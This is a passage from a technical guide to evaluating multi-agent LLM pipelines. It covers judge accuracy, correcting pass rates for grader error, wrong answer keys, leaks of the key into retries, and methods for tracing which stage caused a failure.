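The judge returns a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", with a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence for "not sure" must be at most 0.6.

Because the agents review only answers the program has rejected, they can raise a score but never lower it. They can accept a correct answer written in unusual notation, but they can also accept a wrong answer that the program rightly rejected. A team that copies the design should therefore have people check a sample of the answers the agents accepted. Since 68 of the 158 answers are text, the judge may decide a large part of the score.

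*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses a model for the comparison from the start: GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, grades short answers to olympiad-style questions. The prompt contains the problem, the reference answer and the attempted answer, with instructions to grade strictly but fairly. The judge should accept equivalent formulas, other names for the same compound, answers that match after a change of units, and numbers "within 1 decimal place rounding" of the reference. It reasons step by step and ends with a line that contains only its verdict.

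The rounding rule makes the verdict depend on the unit of the key. Suppose the judge rounds both numbers to one decimal place in the key's unit. If the key is 22.3 minutes, the judge accepts "1340 s" but rejects "22 min" and "0.37 h". If the key is 0.372 hours, it rounds to 0.4, and the judge accepts every time from 21 to 27 minutes. A percentage tolerance avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues prevent some of these difficulties when they write the questions. Their guidelines require a single number or formula as the answer, definitions for all its variables, and explicit instructions about units and signs. A later implementation of *FrontierScience* adds the advice to keep the same judge model throughout a comparison, because a change of judge could otherwise look like a change in the solvers.

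### Checking a judge against fixed rules

A team can test a judge on answers that a program can also grade. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) did this in *KCSAT-ML*, a benchmark of problems from South Korea's college entrance examination. Their judge, a version of GPT-5, checks only whether the final answer matches the key.

Of the 339 problems in the main set, 227 have whole numbers as answers. Fixed rules could extract a final answer from 70,431 (74.1%) of the 95,072 replies to these problems. The rules and the judge agreed on 99.31% of those answers. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge passed an answer that the rules failed, and in the other 132 it did the reverse.

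Most of the disagreements probably came from the rules. When the reply contained only the answer or put it in a marked box, the two methods disagreed on 20 of 44,982 replies. The other 463 disagreements came when the program had to guess which number was the answer by looking for a typical phrase or reading the last line. It often picked an intermediate result from a long derivation. This is good evidence for requiring a marked answer line.

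The test covers the easiest kind of comparison, though. It leaves out the quarter of replies that the rules could not parse and the 112 problems whose answers are not whole numbers, such as fractions or formulas. Teams most need a judge for those cases. To test a judge on formulas, a team could write known answers in several equivalent forms, add near misses such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of two, and count the judge's mistakes.

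### Using a keyed sample to measure the grader

Many pipelines work mainly on problems without an answer key, where the share of answers that the grader passes is a poor guide to the share that is correct. Researchers can measure the gap between the two shares on a smaller set of problems that have keys.

Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate. The grader passes a share 1 − r of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so the total share it passes is

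q = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Solving for a gives

a = (q − f) / (1 − r − f)

Suppose a grader passes 60% of the answers, and its error rates on keyed problems are f = 0.494, the average for TeamBench's Verifiers, and r = 0.19. Then

a = (0.60 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.19 − 0.494) = 0.106 / 0.316 ≈ 0.34

About a third of the answers are correct, although the grader passed three fifths. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

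*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula in terms of sensitivity (1 − r) and specificity (1 − f). Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The error rates carry over.** The grader must be as reliable on the new answers as on the keyed ones. Harder problems or a different solver can break this assumption, since graders tend to be more lenient towards answers from their own model family.
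- **The samples are independent.** *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) makes this assumption about the keyed answers and the new ones when it derives the formula's margin of error.
- **The grader can tell right from wrong.** If f + r is close to 1, the grader passes correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The denominator is then close to zero and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the estimate becomes unstable.
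- **The keys are correct.** A wrong key makes the grader's error rates look different from what they are.

The result can also fall outside the possible range. If the grader in the example had passed only 45% of the answers, the formula would give −14%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero in a study that uses a model to find similar pairs of items. With a grader this weak, a negative result may also mean that the error rates have changed.

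### How many keyed answers are enough

The estimate inherits the uncertainty in q, f and r. If n is the number of new answers, m₀ the number of wrong answers in the keyed sample and m₁ the number of correct ones, the standard error of a is approximately

√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + a² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (1 − r − f)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times this value. The table shows the margins when a third of the new answers are correct.

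| False acceptance | False rejection | Wrong answers with keys | Correct answers with keys | New answers | Margin (points either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.494 | 0.19 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 0.494 | 0.19 | 650 | 260 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 |

For the weak grader, 200 keyed answers are far too few. The estimate of 34% could be anywhere from 10% to 58%, and narrowing the margin to ten points takes about 900 keyed answers. The second row has more wrong answers than correct ones because, in this example, uncertainty about f adds more error to the estimate than uncertainty about r. With a good grader, 200 keyed answers are enough for a margin of five points.

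A team with a weak grader may do better to ignore it. If the team can randomly sample 200 of the new answers and establish the correct results for them, it can estimate the share of correct answers with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Using a similar number of keyed answers to correct the grader's total would give a margin of 24 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method, PPI++, that combines the two sources:

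estimate = keyed accuracy + λ × (share passed among new answers − share passed among keyed answers)

PPI++ chooses λ to reduce the uncertainty. When λ is zero, the estimate is the accuracy on the keyed sample. The drawback is that PPI++ needs keyed answers from the solver under test, whereas the older formula can reuse one set of grader error rates for several solvers, provided those rates are the same for each.

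### Wrong keys

When the answer key is wrong, the comparison marks correct answers as incorrect. This lowers better solvers' scores more, because they give more correct answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, were likely wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* examined the collection's 202 text-only physics questions. Physicists reviewed the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and found a faulty question or answer key in 86. At least 43% of the 202 therefore have such a fault, and the share could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 104. If no answer to a question with a fault would be marked correct, a perfect solver would score at most 57%.

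Some of these faults are simple. One key from Humanity's Last Exam gives a negative value for a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed, yet its key is 33 nanoseconds. One question in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, does not specify which of two common spin conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

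Answer keys in school mathematics also contain errors, though fewer. In 2025, a team including Joshua and Edward Vendrow revised the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the collection Cobbe and colleagues published. They removed 110 questions as faulty or ambiguous and corrected the answers to 10 more, about 9% in total.

Selecting questions that models fail makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. If the writers discard every question that the model gets right, 190 sound questions remain along with all 50 faulty ones, and the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Wang and colleagues used such a filter for FrontierScience, but independent experts then checked every question, and the team dropped any on which the writer and the reviewer could not agree.

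Wrong keys also distort measurements of a grader's accuracy. Suppose a solver answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, a perfect grader checks its answers, and 10 of the problems have wrong keys. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, eight of them belong to problems the solver got right. Comparison with the keys then marks the 20 real errors and these eight correct answers as wrong. The grader accepts the eight, so its false-acceptance rate appears to be 8 out of 28, or 29%, when it is actually zero.

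A team can look for wrong keys by having an expert solve the questions on which several strong solvers agree with one another but not with the key. It should also check some questions on which the solvers match the key. On four of its six benchmarks, the physics audit reviewed only rejected answers, so it could find correct answers that had failed but not wrong answers that had passed.

Removing faulty questions can itself bias the score. Of the 116 physics questions that the auditors kept from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol had already matched the key at least once on 104. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second figure comes from a set selected partly on whether the model had matched the key. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems, is more reliable because experts checked all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and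 dropped one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Two experts each labeled the cause of error for 196 of the rejected answers and chose the same label for 140, or 71%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one blamed the question or answer key and the other blamed the grader. Both labels attribute the error to something other than the model, so these disagreements matter less for its score.

### Faulty checking programs

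Open problems have no known answer to compare with, but for some of them a program can check whether an object the solver has found, such as a graph or a polynomial, has the required properties. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 such problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a separately written program for each.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were removed from the set in July 2026 because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". They would therefore have rejected some correct solutions. A program can also be too lenient. HorizonMath, another set of open problems, accepts a proposed formula if it matches a precise numerical value, so a solver could pass by writing in the number itself. The benchmark uses a language model to reject such answers.

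Even a correct grading program may never pass any answer, because the problem may have no solution. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. A score of zero on one of those is not evidence about the solver. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because the solver can prove that the conjecture is false.

A team should test a checking program before using it to grade solvers. The tests need several correct answers in different forms, including unusual ones, and wrong answers that resemble them. A program tested only on the reference solution may reject other valid answers.

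### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Matching the answer key does not show that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a solver assumes that the heater's power is proportional to the voltage and gets 750 W. Although the problem rules out heat loss, it then assumes that half the heat escapes, which leaves 375 W. The two mistakes cancel, and the solver returns the correct 1,340 s.

The judge in *KCSAT-ML* would pass this answer because it ignores the reasoning. Park and colleagues therefore warn that their results describe outcomes, not how a model reached them.

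Changing the numbers can expose the mistakes. At a third of the rated voltage, the correct power is a ninth of 1,500 W, or about 167 W, and the correct time is 3,014 s. The faulty method gives 250 W and 2,009 s. For problems with a known formula, a program can generate several such variants with their correct answers, and the solver has to get all of them right. This also catches a solver that has memorised the original answer.

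Another option is a rubric, which lists steps and the points for each. FrontierScience grades its research questions with a ten-point rubric and a pass mark of seven. Some points are for intermediate results, such as a correct equation, so a lucky final answer earns little. But a solution with a wrong conclusion can still pass if it loses no more than three points. The prompt requires the judge to follow the rubric even when the rubric seems mistaken. This keeps the grading consistent but hides faults in the rubric, so a team could let the judge report suspected faults without changing the score.

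Conversely, a solver can get the physics right and still give a wrong final answer. One physics question asked for the sum of three factors, 48, 16 and 128. In four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found all three but then added their reciprocals instead. A comparison with the key correctly fails these answers, but it gives them the same score as an answer with no correct physics.

### Keys that leak into the pipeline

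Comparing an answer with the known correct one is meaningful only if the solver produced it without seeing the correct one. The restater is the most likely source of a leak, because a team may give it the complete record of a problem, including the solution. It might then reveal the correct answer, 22.3, by asking the solver for "a time in minutes, such as 22.3".

Answer keys can also be used in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, show one copy of a model the correct answer and a finished attempt, and train another copy to predict the likely pitfalls from the task alone. The key affects what the model learns from the training problems, but it does not help with a test problem unless that problem is also in the training set.

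The safest arrangement keeps the key in a separate program that starts only after the pipeline has returned its final answer. Where a team suspects a leak, it can run three tests:

1. **Search the restatement.** A program looks for the key in every plausible unit (22.3, 1340 and 0.372 for the heater) and for intermediate results such as 375 and 502,320. Values that also appear in the original are harmless.
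2. **Plant a false key.** If someone replaces 22.3 minutes with 31.7 in the records and the solver starts to return 31.7, the key is reaching it.
3. **Remove a necessary fact.** Without the 115 V supply, the problem has no definite answer. A solver that still returns 22.3 minutes much more often with the key in the records than without it must be getting information from the key.

The second test also catches leaks through the grader. In a loop, a grader that has the key may write "your time is about four times too short", which gives the solver the answer.

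### Letting the key decide when to retry

An answer key can leak even when no agent sees it. If a program compares each answer with the key and triggers another attempt whenever they differ, every retry reveals to the solver that its last answer was wrong.

On a question with four options, a solver that knows nothing and guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right. If it can try again after each wrong guess and never repeats an option, its chance rises to 50% with two guesses and 75% with three. Even if it forgot its earlier guesses, it would have a 58% chance with three guesses (1 − 0.75³).

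The same effect can look like self-correction. Suppose a solver answers 60% of the questions correctly on its first try, then guesses up to twice among the three remaining options whenever the answer key shows it was wrong. It would find two thirds of the missing answers and reach 87% without detecting any of its own errors. On a user's new questions, its accuracy would stay at 60%, because there would be no answer key to trigger the retries.

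The corrected scores in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* show the size of the effect with real models. Each model tried each of the 116 physics questions kept from Humanity's Last Exam four times. One score is the average accuracy, and the other counts a question as solved if any attempt matched the key.

| Model | Average of four attempts (%) | At least one of four correct (%) | Difference (points) |
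|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.7 | 91.4 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.8 | 82.8 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 78.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.8 | 60.3 | 21.6 |

Using the answer key to choose among attempts also narrows the gap between strong and weak models. GPT-5.6-Sol leads GLM-5.3-Flash by 28 points on average, but by only 13 when one correct attempt in four is enough. The second score is useful when, for example, a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt without a key, but it does not measure what a user gets from a single answer.

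In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some early reported gains from self-correction depended on using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When the models they tested had to decide without those answers, accuracy generally fell.

The title's claim is now too broad. Some models in Liu and Meng's later tests became more accurate by revising their answers without an answer key, and DeepSeekMath-V2 learned in training to find faults in its own proofs. The objection to the method still applies to any pipeline with a loop, whichever model it uses.

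A fair test fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance and has the pipeline choose its final answer by a grader's verdict or a majority vote, without access to the key. The program then compares that answer with the key. If the team changes its prompts after seeing the results, it needs fresh problems for the next test, because repeatedly adjusting prompts against the same keys is a slower way of retrying until the answers match.

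## Finding the stage that failed

When the final answer differs from the key, the team knows that the pipeline failed but not which stage to repair. In the heater problem, an answer of 335 s could come from a restater that left out the 115 V supply or from a solver that ignored it. To find out which stage failed, the team needs a record of what each stage received and returned.

### A procedure for tracing a failure

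1. **Rule out the key and the checking program.** A wrong key, or a program that can't read the answer, makes a sound pipeline look faulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same advice about the environment the agents run in, since a missing file permission or a broken software dependency can make a correct action look like a mistake.

2. **Log every stage's input and output.** The log should hold the exact text, the prompt, the model version and the settings, so that the team can run any stage again.

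3. **Score each output separately.** A program compares each stage's answer with the key. Intermediate values can have keys too, such as 375 W and 502,320 J for the heater.

4. **Mark repairs and harms.** Over many problems, the counts give each stage's repair and harm rates, which determine whether it raises accuracy.

5. **Correct one output and rerun the later stages.** Everything before the corrected output stays the same. If the pipeline now succeeds, the error in that output probably mattered. Models vary from run to run, so the team should also rerun the later stages without the correction.

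Suppose 18 failed problems have faulty restatements. Rerunning them unchanged solves 2 by luck, and rerunning them with corrected restatements solves 13, so the correction gains 11. The other 5 still fail, most likely because of the solver. When the evidence fits several causes equally well, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the case as unresolved.

### Barrak's rule for assigning blame

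Barrak automated the scoring for a pipeline that answers multiple-choice questions. The Planner proposes an answer, the Executor answers with the Planner's proposal in view, and the Critic sees both and gives the final answer. A program compares all three with the key. If the final answer is wrong, it assigns the blame as follows:

- If the Executor was right, it blames the Critic.
- If the Executor was wrong but the Planner was right, it blames the Executor.
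- If both were wrong, it blames the Planner.

| Planner | Executor | Critic (final answer) | Repairs and harms | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | None | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic harms | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Executor harms, Critic repairs | None |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor harms | Executor |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Executor repairs | None |
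| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Executor repairs, Critic harms | Critic |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Critic repairs | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Planner |

The Planner gets the blame in only one of the eight patterns, when every stage is wrong.

### Does the first stage cause most failures?

Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions. The table shows how often each model was wrong as Planner.

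| Planner | Programming, 127 questions (%) | Logic, 283 questions (%) | Exams, 263 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 28.6 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 15.2 | 7.4 |

Barrak concludes that the vast majority of failures that later stages do not repair originate with the Planner. The published figures make it possible to test this on the exam questions. Barrak presents the repair and harm rates as totals for all the experiments, but they fit the exam results exactly if they are shares of all the exam runs. They then convert to these counts for the 2,104 runs (eight combinations of 263 questions):

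| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Spoiled | Wrong answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) | 228 |

The later stages changed only 30 right answers to wrong ones, so at most 30 of the 228 failures had a right answer at any stage. In the remaining failures, at least 198 (87%), all three stages were wrong. The rule attributes all of these to the Planner by convention.

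That pattern may occur because the Planner's wrong answer misled the other two, or because the question was too hard for all three. To tell which, a team could hide the Planner's answer and see whether the Executor still fails. Correcting the Planner's answer would not be a fair test, because that would give the Executor the right answer.

Barrak did not run that test, but the results show that the later stages matter a great deal. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the pipeline failed on 60 of the 263 exam questions. It failed on only 24 when GPT-4o remained the Planner but Claude was the Executor and Gemini the Critic. The rule assigns at least 46 of the 60 failures to the Planner, yet better models in the other two roles prevented many of them.

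This Planner answers the question directly, so its error rate also doesn't measure how well a model would restate a problem. A model that often picks the wrong option might still restate problems faithfully.

The same figures cast doubt on Barrak's conclusion that structured handoffs with blame tracking raised accuracy by up to 36 points. The 36-point gain was on the programming questions, where the all-Claude pipeline scored 61.4% with simple handoffs and 97.6% with structured ones. But Claude's answers as Planner, before any handoff, were already 96.1% correct on average, while Claude answering alone in the baseline test scored only 53.5% on the same questions. Most of the gain must therefore come from a difference in how the first call worked, such as its prompt or how the program read its answer.

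The published repair rates are also a misleading way to compare models. As Executor, Claude has a rate of 10.0% and Gemini 1.3%, but Claude followed the error-prone GPT-4o in one combination and Gemini never did. If each Planner made errors equally often in every combination, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received and Gemini about a seventh. That would cut Claude's lead from a factor of about eight to under four. Barrak recommends Gemini as Planner, Claude as Executor and GPT-4o as Critic. This combination matched Gemini alone on the exam and programming questions and scored 0.7 points lower on logic.

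### Adapting the rule to a restater

A restatement contains no answer to compare with the key, so a team has to score it another way. It can check the restatement against the original item by item and mark it as faithful or not. It can also solve the problem exactly as restated and use the result as the restatement's own key. For example, if the heater delivers 1,500 W in the restatement, that key is 335 s. A solver that returns 335 s has made no mistake, and one that returns 168 s has added an error. If the restatement lacks a necessary fact, it has no key, and the team should record that instead.

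The table adapts Barrak's rule to a grader that only passes or fails answers. "Correct" means the answer matches the original problem's answer key.

| Restatement faithful? | Answer correct? | Verdict | First stage to examine | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pass | None | – |
| Yes | Yes | Fail | Grader | False rejection |
| Yes | No | Pass | Solver | False acceptance |
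| Yes | No | Fail | Solver | – |
| No | Yes | Pass | Restater | Repair by the solver, or luck |
| No | Yes | Fail | Restater | Repair or luck, and false rejection |
| No | No | Pass | Restater | False acceptance; whether the answer fits the restatement |
| No | No | Fail | Restater | Whether the answer fits the restatement |

In the last two rows, the team should correct the restatement and rerun the solver before concluding that the restater caused the failure, because the solver might have failed even with a correct restatement. Unlike a plan from Barrak's Planner, a restatement can be corrected without revealing the answer, as long as the correction adds no steps of the solution.

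The last column matters because several stages can fail on one problem. If the restater omits the supply voltage and the grader accepts 335 s as the answer, a single label would hide the grader's error. The remedy also depends on what the grader was given. If it had only the restatement, it needs the original problem as well. If it already had the original, it needs a better prompt or model.

### Kinds of failure in the MAST taxonomy

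Patterns of right and wrong answers can point to a stage, but they do not explain what happened there. To help explain failures, Cemri and colleagues built MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of failure types. Their annotators read more than 150 logs from five multi-agent systems and recorded the failures they found without using a predefined list. Logs in the study averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on them.

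Three annotators then independently applied the draft list to five logs. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the definitions, agreement rose to 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five logs. It was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the list.

The final list has 14 types of failure in three groups. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining logs, bringing the total to more than 200. With examples in its prompt, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

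| Group | Share of failures (%) | Most common types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8 | Repeating steps (17.1), disobeying the task's requirements (11.0) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9 | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0), not asking for clarification (11.7) |
| Task verification | 21.3 | Stopping too early (7.8), missing or incomplete checks (6.8), incorrect checks (6.7) |

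Missing, incomplete and incorrect checks make up 13.5% of all failures. MAST assigns an error to the place where it began, so this figure leaves out errors that began elsewhere and that a verifier later missed. The shares are also rough, since a diagram elsewhere in the same paper puts verification at 31.4% of failures instead of 21.3%.

One verification failure came from ChatDev, the simulated software company. Its chess program passed every review but accepted illegal moves, because the reviewers had checked superficial matters such as whether the code compiled.

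Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix two systems. In AG2, a student agent and an assistant solved school mathematics problems. One change gave them a clearer prompt with a verification section, and another replaced them with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. In ChatDev, the researchers first rewrote the role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a discussion and testers had to look for special cases. They then made the process a loop that ended when the chief technology officer agent was satisfied or the rounds ran out.

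| System and task | Original (%) | Clearer prompts or roles (%) | New structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |

In AG2, a better prompt did at least as well as three specialised agents. The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points in ChatDev, is an increase from 8 to 13 of 32 tasks. Even if the new structure solved every task the old one had, five extra successes would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Cemri and colleagues call the improvements insufficient and argue that reliable systems need deeper organisational changes.

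A general list of failure types may not fit a particular pipeline. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, which derives failure types from a system's own logs. It accepts a list only if independent annotators apply it consistently to logs that weren't used to create it.

### Asking a model to find the failure

Reading logs by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a model could do it. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

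The labels follow a definition much like the rerun test. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest. The experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have changed.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log all at once or one step at a time. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues later tested newer models on part of the dataset. The short logs have up to ten steps, and the long ones up to 130.

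| Model and method | Short logs: right agent (%) | Short logs: right step (%) | Long logs: right agent (%) | Long logs: right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o with the key, whole log | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o with the key, step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
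| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Newer models are much better at this task, but they still name the wrong step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones. Their scores are based on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so their ranking is uncertain. Having the answer key can help. When GPT-4o read the short logs step by step, it found the right step 25.5% of the time with the key and 15.3% without it.

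More elaborate methods improve on a plain prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, had a model map which steps depended on which, then estimate, without rerunning the task, how correcting each suspect step would change the outcome. Across six models, this found the right step in 44.8% of short logs and 20.7% of long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method. It took about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for a single prompt. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method and also finds that every method it compares is markedly worse at naming the step at fault than at naming the agent.

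Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activations may contain information about a failure that is missing from its answers. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the failed step in 47.6% of short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. Some of this gap may come from training, because the classifier had learned from labelled logs in the same dataset and the prompted model had not.

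A solver–manager pipeline with three stages and an answer key needs such methods less, because a program can score the solver's answer and the grader's verdict directly. A model is more useful for describing the error once the team knows which stage to look at. Its mistakes also matter less when its results are combined across many cases than when it judges a single case. In one system with many logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. Knowing which agent that is is often enough to choose what to repair first.

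Finding the earliest error may not explain why a run failed, because successful runs contain errors too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates among agents with 500 successful ones and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, while failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative, and suggests that a team should ask which later stage could have caught the error as well as where it began.

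### When an agent reports another agent's error

Scoring a stage's output can go wrong if the output discusses other agents' answers. In an early version of a study of agents planning a trip together, Rodrigues reported that sharing every agent's output with its teammates raised the agents' rate of false statements from 49.2% to 65.8%. Rodrigues took this to mean that errors were spreading, but withdrew that claim in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

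The booking agent's instructions contained a deliberately wrong destination. The other agents often noticed the conflict and wrote, in effect, that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona. In a later revision of the experiment, the judge was told to flag any statement that contradicted the facts, so it counted these accurate reports as errors. Rodrigues had three other models re-score 1,832 saved outputs from that revision. For each fact, the models recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to someone else, asserted the right value or did not mention the fact.

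| How the judges scored each fact | Agents work separately (%) | Agents see all outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge: any contradiction | 28.9 | 55.4 |
| New judges: any wrong value, asserted or attributed | 27.3 | 47.3 |
| New judges: wrong value asserted as the agent's own | 12.5 | 10.4 |

Teammates who had seen the wrong destination attributed it to someone else in 49 of their 50 outputs and asserted it in none. Sharing outputs therefore increased mentions of wrong values but not assertions of them.

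The second finding is less secure than the first. In 40 new trials under each condition, with Claude models as judges, sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points when both judges had to agree and raised it by 1.6 points when either was enough. Nobody has yet checked the judges' labels by hand. Rodrigues could not re-score the original runs because the logs contained only the judge's summaries of the outputs, which is a good reason to log the full text.

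The same mistake could penalize a grader for catching an error. If the grader writes "335 s is wrong because the supply is 115 V", a program that searches its text for wrong values would count 335 s against it. Barrak's rule avoids this because each stage returns a single letter. In other pipelines, each stage can put its own answer or verdict on a marked line, and a judge can apply Rodrigues's four labels to the rest of the text.

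### Repairing one weak stage

*Know the Ropes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how testing each stage alone can identify the one to repair. The first problem was to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a bag's weight limit. A program passed data among three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The Worker added one item at a time to every combination found so far, and after each item the Trimmer removed duplicates and overweight combinations. At the end, the Reporter picked the combination with the highest value.

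The pipeline solved 18% of problems with three items and 4% of those with eight. In a single call, the same model solved 60% of the three-item problems. Li and colleagues then gave each agent correct inputs and compared its outputs with known answers, to separate each stage's own errors from those passed on by earlier stages. The weak stage was the Trimmer, which was right 54% of the time on lists of up to 8 combinations and 5% of the time on lists of 25 to 32.

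They trained only the Trimmer, on 1,200 worked examples, and left the other agents unchanged.

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmer alone, 1 to 8 combinations | 54 | 95 |
| Trimmer alone, 25 to 32 combinations | 5 | 67 |
| Whole pipeline, 3 items | 18 | 95 |
| Whole pipeline, 8 items | 4 | 70 |

The Trimmer runs once for every item, so small improvements in its accuracy compound. A stage that is right 95% of the time completes eight runs without an error about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), compared with less than 1% for a stage that is right 54% of the time. Training the model on the whole problem, without separate agents, gave 3% accuracy with eight items.

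In a second case, Li and colleagues repaired a stage by splitting it. Six agents running on o3-mini assigned workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, following a standard method that repeatedly looks for zeros in a table of costs. In the original version, one agent had to find the smallest set of rows and columns that covered every zero, and it was right only 84% of the time on large tables. The team split this task between two agents. One picked out zeros that shared no row or column, and was right 100% of the time. The other used those zeros to find the covering rows and columns, and was right 97% of the time. The pipeline's accuracy rose from 78% to 97% on problems with 12 jobs and from 56% to 84% on those with 15.

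Both cases favour the method. The problems have exact rules, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the Trimmer's job without error, which would be a better repair than training a model. Li and colleagues also needed the correct output for every stage, not just the final answer, and they describe finding the weak stage without those outputs as an open problem.
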